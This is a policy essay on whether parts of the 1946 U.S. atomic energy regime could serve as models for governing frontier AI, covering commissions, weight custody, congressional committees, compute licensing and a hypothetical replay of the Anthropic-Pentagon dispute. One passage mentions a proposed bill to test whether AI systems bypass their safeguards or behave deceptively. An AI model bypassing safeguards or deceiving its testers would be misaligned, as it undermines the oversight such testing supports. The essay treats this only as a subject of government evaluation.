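Many of the best-known criticisms concern treaties. Horowitz and Kahn criticize the idea of an international regime that withholds key materials from some countries, and their point about scarcity is strongest against that idea. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) criticizes proposals for an AI version of the IAEA. By contrast, *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish institute FIIA, argues that arms control still offers useful concepts, and that the nuclear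 arms race is a warning about how competition can spread unsafe technology.

| Difference from 1946 | Effect on treaties | Effect on domestic control |
|---|---|---|
| No material as scarce as plutonium | Severe, because other suppliers can undercut a ban | Moderate while frontier training needs large data centres |
| Software is hard to inspect | Severe, because a state can refuse entry | Smaller, because Congress can require access |
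| Weights can be copied | Severe | Severe once someone publishes or steals them |
| Private ownership | Moderate, because states must answer for companies | Severe for a monopoly, smaller for licensing |
| Many uses | Makes a ban hard to define | Severe for one agency covering every use |
| Foreign rivals | The reason to seek a treaty | Raises the political cost of any delay |
| No mass harm so far | States disagree about the danger | Weakens the case for secrecy orders in court |

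Gibbons's objection to unelected executives is purely domestic, and a treaty would not resolve it. LaRoche and Panda argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that for AI, as for nuclear weapons, governing the technology at home is harder and more urgent than building an international framework.

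## Which parts of the 1946 system could be used for AI?

The 1946 Act created a government monopoly, but it also included five measures that Congress could use without a monopoly: a civilian commission with several members, custody of the technology by someone other than its military user, a formal way for the military to object, a joint congressional committee with a right to information, and public control of the scarce input. Each has a possible counterpart for frontier AI. Most would need changes, partly because they failed in known ways and partly because the Supreme Court has since limited what Congress can do.

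### A commission that the president can dismiss

An AI commission modeled on the 1946 one would have five full-time members with staggered terms. It would write safety rules for the largest developers and inspect their models. In September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna of California called for a federal regulator similar to those for nuclear energy and aviation, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Five commissioners run the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), while a single administrator runs the Federal Aviation Administration.

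The usual reason for preferring a commission is that a president cannot replace all its members at once. *Trump v. Slaughter*, the June 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), mostly removed that advantage. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that because the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, he must be free to dismiss any official who exercises part of it. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Court had protected FTC members because it considered their work partly legislative and partly judicial.

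The ruling covers only the FTC, but the Court described executive power broadly. An agency exercises it by carrying out a mandate from Congress "against private parties", which includes writing binding rules, deciding cases in its own tribunals and suing in federal court. A commission that licensed AI developers would do at least one of these and probably all three. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court let Congress protect the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", but a commission founded in 2027 would have no such tradition.

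Congress could still make a commission harder for one party to control. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority for decisions. If the president's party held three of the five seats and every decision needed four votes, it would need at least one vote from the other party. The president could dismiss both minority members, but the remaining three would be too few to make any decision.

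The effect of that deadlock would depend on whether developers needed a licence from the commission to release a model. If they did, a deadlock would stop all releases, so a president who wanted fast releases would have a reason to keep the commission working. If they could release a model unless the commission objected, he could deregulate the industry by dismissing two people. A strict licence rule would be safer in this respect but harder to defend in court, because Mark and Scher expect judges to look for prompt decisions and a deadlocked commission could not make any.

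The atomic commissioners had legal protection from removal in 1949, but Truman still overruled their majority on the hydrogen bomb. The Commission's duty to make nuclear power succeed did more damage in the 1950s, because it led the commissioners to approve the Fermi reactor before they were satisfied that it was safe. An AI commission responsible for both promoting AI and regulating its safety could make the same mistake, even if its members were protected from removal.

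### Keeping the model away from its military user

The equivalent of civilian custody would be a civilian agency that kept the weights of the models the armed forces use. Officers would send their prompts to the agency's computers instead of running their own copy, as they now do with Claude, so the agency could record their requests and refuse some.

Nobody in Congress appears to be proposing this. In the nearest plan, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that the United States, its allies and private companies form a partnership to train frontier models at heavily secured sites. The partnership would begin with a pilot project and gradually absorb the companies' own efforts. Belfield thinks this would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than leaving the work to large technology companies or a single state. The plan would still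 need a separate rule to keep the model weights from the partner governments' defence ministries.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes the much smaller step of writing guidelines for protecting AI weights from theft and testing them in a government facility. A civilian holder would need this kind of practice. RAND, a research organisation, grades security for weights on five levels, and Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached the third, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

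A civilian agency can also inspect a model without holding it. KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks* describes the ATOMIC Act, introduced by Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat. The Department of Energy, which inherited the Commission's weapons laboratories, would use them to test whether AI systems could produce sensitive nuclear information, bypass their safeguards or behave deceptively. Companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years would have to give the department access. The department would report to Congress within a year and then annually for the rest of the seven-year programme.

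Civilian custody would create two problems for the military that General Nichols would have recognised. Commanders would depend on another agency's computers and on a network link that an enemy could cut, and the civilians running the system would see some very secret requests. So the arrangement is probably a poor fit for models that soldiers use in combat. It would suit intelligence analysis better, where a delay of seconds or even hours often matters less and where much of the danger to Americans' privacy lies.

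Civilian custody of the bomb ended because the 1946 Act let presidents transfer any number of weapons to the military. The same unlimited power would be even riskier for AI because a model's weights can be copied. A president could order bombs returned to a vault, but once the Pentagon had the weights, nobody could be sure of recovering every copy. A law on civilian custody of AI would therefore have to restrict the first transfer.

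### Letting the military object

If a civilian agency delayed a model or limited its uses, the armed forces would need a way to argue that this endangered the country. The Military Liaison Committee provided one in 1946 without giving officers a vote. Creating a similar committee for AI would be legally simple, since Congress can require agencies to consult each other and let the president settle their disputes.

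The idea has no obvious sponsor. The nearest existing body is the Super Intelligence Force, which has a senior Pentagon official among its vice chairs. The Pentagon has little reason to ask for a procedure in which it might lose, because it can already exclude an AI supplier under two statutes.

Congress would need to change two features of the original Military Liaison Committee. The committee decided for itself which matters were military. Nearly every frontier model has some military use, so the same rule would let the Pentagon claim an interest in almost any decision about AI. The law could instead list the subjects, such as weapons, intelligence and the security of defence networks. Also, only the military side could appeal. A better version would let the civilian agency appeal too, and perhaps the developer.

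A formal route for disputes would not stop a defense secretary from going straight to the president, as Louis Johnson did over the hydrogen bomb. But Congress could require both sides to write down their reasons and send it a copy before a decision took effect. The Pentagon would have found this requirement awkward in early 2026, when it wrote down its reasons for acting against Anthropic only after the action was announced.

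### The debate over a committee on AI

Members of Congress have shown more interest in creating something like the Joint Committee. In September 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Bill Foster discussed a House select committee on AI with Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona requested one for the Senate on 9 September, and Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico did the same on 24 September. Luján argued that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane", because it concerns committees on subjects from biotechnology to financial markets. He did not specify the committee's membership or exact powers (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

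*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls for a committee of both houses. The think tank is most worried about automated AI research, in which AI systems build better ones. It considers the threat serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

After the November elections, the idea became part of the contest to lead the Senate's Democrats. On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, asking for a "day-one plan" on AI. He had not endorsed either of them. Hickenlooper (2026) wanted outside evaluation of models, rules on cyber and biological risks, and a possible ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself without human control). He also suggested a select committee with the "power and resources" to help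 the Senate keep up.

Van Hollen supported him and went further, saying "I do think we need a joint committee". Other senior members were less enthusiastic, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details. Bernie Sanders, expected to chair the committee on health, education and labour, said AI had to be a priority whatever method Congress chose. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", although he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risks.

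Cruz's objection applies more to the 1946 model than to most current proposals, because the Joint Committee did take atomic energy away from other committees. Luján and Hickenlooper want a committee that would "complement" the existing ones. That is easier to accept, but such a committee could hold hearings and write recommendations while the existing committees kept control of legislation. Congress has already tried weaker versions. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate working group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, and Hickenlooper now complains of a "perception that we haven't done anything".

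As of December 2026, the existing committees have the advantage. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader on 1 December, and he has not said whether he supports a joint committee. Lau and colleagues report that Jeffries, the expected speaker, declined in October to rule out a House panel, but that some incoming chairs have since lobbied against it. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

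Trump's veto is less of an obstacle to creating a congressional committee on AI than to most AI legislation. Either house can create a select committee by its own resolution, and the two can create a joint committee without the president's signature, though opponents in the Senate could still filibuster a resolution. Requiring agencies and companies to keep a committee "fully and currently informed" would take a statute, which the president could veto. For now, Congress can only request information or subpoena it. National Law Review reports that House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. A company can ignore that request until it is subpoenaed, and a committee can't ask for records of an incident it doesn't know about.

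The current arrangement also leaves some interested members uninformed. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained in November that its chairman had excluded the committee from interviews with Nvidia's chief executive and general counsel. A joint committee might prevent this, but the old one kept most of what it knew to itself and pushed for more reactors and weapons. A successor would need rotating membership, a duty to share its findings with other committees, and no control over spending on AI development. Each of these limits would make it less powerful than the original and probably less attractive to ambitious members.

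### Licensing chips, training runs or companies

Compute is the nearest equivalent to fissionable material, and a government could regulate it without owning it. Belfield points out that many steps in AI chip production have only one to three suppliers worldwide, while each type of export-controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He expects that regulators could concentrate on the five to ten largest developers.

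His plan would begin with training runs above a certain size. Many governments have used 10^26 arithmetic operations as a threshold, including the United States in a 2023 executive order that Trump later rescinded. Control would then tighten in stages:

1. A developer tells the government before it starts a run above the threshold.
2. It later has to submit a risk assessment, similar to the safety case for a nuclear power station, and eventually needs approval before training.
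3. Owners of large data centres report how customers use their chips. An auditor can send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer suggests that a chip may be busy with a run nobody reported.
4. Independent testers examine the finished model, and the regulator decides whether the developer may release it.

Under Belfield's plan, only developers that complied could gather enough advanced chips for a frontier training run, which would give the regulator an effective sanction without a monopoly. But the plan assumes that dangerous abilities require enormous amounts of computing. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many smaller sites, would weaken the plan. He also expected each company to do only one or two frontier runs a year.

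Mark and Scher would require developers to get a licence at three points: before training a model, before publishing its weights, and before letting customers use it over the internet. They compare this with drug approval, which follows a product from early tests to monitoring after sale. They also advise Congress to specify when a developer gains a legal entitlement to proceed, because courts would then require fair procedures before the government took that entitlement away.

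The history of the Fermi reactor supports a check before training. An AI regulator that first examined a model just before its release would face the pressure Justice Douglas described to approve a finished product, with billions already spent. But developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so the regulator would also need a check before release. At the first check, it would have to decide which test results would block a release.

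A federal charter would license the company instead of each model. National Law Review lists a "bank-style" charter among the ideas dividing Democrats, along with licensing, liability and taxation. The federal Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charters national banks, keeps examiners inside the largest ones and can restrict or close a bank that breaks the rules. A chartered AI developer could presumably release models without a new permit for each one, while examiners watched its work throughout the year. This would suit an industry that releases models every few months much better than the two-step licence for reactors would.

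Charters have drawbacks too. Examiners who spend years inside one company may start to see its problems as its managers do. If hospitals and the armed forces relied on a company, revoking its charter would be so disruptive that the threat might not be believable. A national bank's charter also shields it from some state laws, whereas most Democratic proposals would let states keep stricter rules on AI.

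Congress is currently closer to controlling chips abroad than at home. Leaders of both parties in the House support adding export restrictions to the annual defence bill. One measure under discussion, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese users from renting them remotely. Licensing American developers would require a new law, and Trump has opposed binding safety rules.

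### Would the regulator also promote the industry?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the only federal body that specialises in testing frontier models, has no statutory basis. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft bill that would give it one, along with $100 million a year for three years. The centre would evaluate models and write voluntary standards, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft would also have Congress's auditors look for federal rules that burden AI infrastructure. On 25 June the House Science Committee advanced a separate bill by Obernolte on the centre, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

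Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards instead. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the centre within the Commerce Department, would write them, and independent auditors would check models before release.

The law gave the Commission a duty to promote atomic energy, but an agency can also take on a promotional role without such a law, for example because of the department it belongs to or because it needs companies' cooperation.

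| Proposal | Would the regulator also promote AI? |
|---|---|
| Khanna's new agency | It need not. Congress took promotion away from the nuclear regulator in 1974 and from the aviation regulator in 1996. |
| The Trahan–Obernolte centre | Probably. It would sit in the department responsible for helping American business, and would need companies to volunteer. |
| Cantwell's NIST standards | Partly. NIST also works to make American industry more competitive, but outside auditors would do the checking. |
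| The ATOMIC Act's tests | To some extent. The Energy Department supports AI research, though it would only test and report. |
| Belfield's domestic licences | Not by design. |
| Belfield's international agency | Yes. It would spread the benefits of AI as well as monitor safety. |
| Belfield's allied partnership | Yes. It would build the models itself, as the Commission built bombs. |
| A federal charter | It depends on who grants it. A regulator funded by fees from chartered companies would have a reason to keep them in business. |

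Separating the jobs is worth doing, but it leaves some pressure in place, as Trump's 2025 order to the NRC showed.

### The Anthropic dispute under the 1946 rules

This example is the author's own analysis. It assumes that Congress had applied the 1946 Act, as amended in 1949, to frontier AI, treating model weights like atomic weapons. The dispute is over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

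1. **Ownership.** An AI commission would own the weights. Anthropic would be its contractor, as General Electric was at Hanford, and would have received compensation for the model. It could warn the commission that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, but it could not set terms for the military, because the model would no longer be its to sell.
2. **The request.** Hegseth would have to ask the commission for a model without the two restrictions. The commission could say no, perhaps for the reasons Amodei gave.
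3. **The objection.** The Military Liaison Committee would declare the matter military, which it had the right to do. If it concluded that the refusal harmed the Pentagon's work, it could take a complaint to the secretary of defense, who is Hegseth.
4. **The appeal.** Hegseth could refer the dispute to the president, whose decision would be final. He would be appealing on behalf of his own request.
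5. **The shortcut.** Trump would not have to wait for an appeal. Section 6 let the president order the delivery of weapons for any use he thought necessary for national defence. The commission would have to comply, and since *Slaughter* he could also dismiss the commissioners.
6. **Congress.** The commission would have to tell the Joint Committee promptly. Its members could hold hearings and make the quarrel public, but they could not stop the delivery.

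So Trump would have settled the dispute. The 1946 rules would still have improved some of what happened in 2026. Civilian officials outside the Pentagon would have considered the request first, Congress would have heard about it early, and the government would have had no reason to label a company a security risk for refusing to sell. But a different outcome would have required a different president. Truman faced a similar request in 1948 and sided with the civilians.

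Several possible extra rules would not change this. A 60-day wait would give opponents time to organise, but Trump could act once it ended. A veto for the Joint Committee would be unconstitutional under *Chadha*. Congress could require the commission's chairman to agree, but a president who can dismiss the chairman can replace them with someone who will agree.

A statutory ban on the two uses would take the decision away from the president. It might say that no federal agency may use AI for mass surveillance of people in the United States, or let it select and kill people without human supervision, unless Congress has specifically authorised that use by law. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces, and the steel seizure case of 1952 suggests that courts would be sceptical of a president who ignored such a law. The president's lawyers would probably reply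 that the ban interfered with his powers as commander in chief, as the Pentagon's lawyers argued in 1960 about weapons on British aircraft.

Congress would have to define "mass surveillance" and "human supervision" precisely, because the executive's own lawyers would be the first to interpret them. Someone outside the Pentagon would also need to see how the models were used. A civilian agency that ran the models could keep records of their use and send them to Congress. Passing the ban over a veto would take two-thirds of both houses, but Congress could do it without creating a commission or buying any models.

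### The case against a new regulator

Trump has warned that burdensome rules could make the United States lose its technological lead. The shortage of new reactors since 1978 gives critics of such rules some support, although regulation was only one likely cause. A delay of several months matters far more for a model that its developer expects to replace within a year than for a reactor that will run for 40 years. Delaying a model could also hold up useful medical or scientific work.

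How much a regulator would slow AI progress depends largely on what it covers. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that any new rules should apply only to development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. Belfield's checks on very large training runs might meet that standard, but a commission responsible for every use of AI would not. Having no regulator could slow progress too. Fist and colleagues worry that doing nothing could lead to worse policy, such as broad bans on new data centres after a public backlash.

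Regulators can also end up serving the companies they regulate, a problem known as capture. The AI industry's political groups are spending tens of millions of dollars on elections, according to the Hindustan Times, and OpenAI and other companies that welcome oversight in public have sometimes warned against it in private. Disagreements among the companies make it harder for them to control an agency together, but they all have an interest in keeping newcomers out. Belfield replies that only giant companies would reach his threshold and that the paperwork would cost them little. That is true of today's leaders, but a smaller rival would become subject to the rules just as it grew large enough to compete with them. Fist and colleagues warn against any new regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies.

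The third objection has become more serious since *Slaughter*. The Chicago and Oak Ridge scientists feared a commission that answered to nobody, but an AI commission would now answer to the president. In 2026, according to the federal judge in California, the administration used its power as a buyer to punish Anthropic, which had criticised it. Anthropic could still train its models and sell them to everyone else. If the government had also issued training licences, it could have threatened the whole business, and Anthropic might have given way before a court heard its case. Clear standards, written reasons and fast appeals would reduce this danger, but the president would still choose the officials who applied them.

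Liability would give the executive less power than licensing would. Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would let people sue a developer when its AI caused harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person. Judges and juries would decide these cases, and no official could withhold a licence from a company for political reasons. But courts mostly act after the damage, and a developer responsible for a catastrophe might be unable to pay. Congress tried to solve this second problem for nuclear power in 1957.
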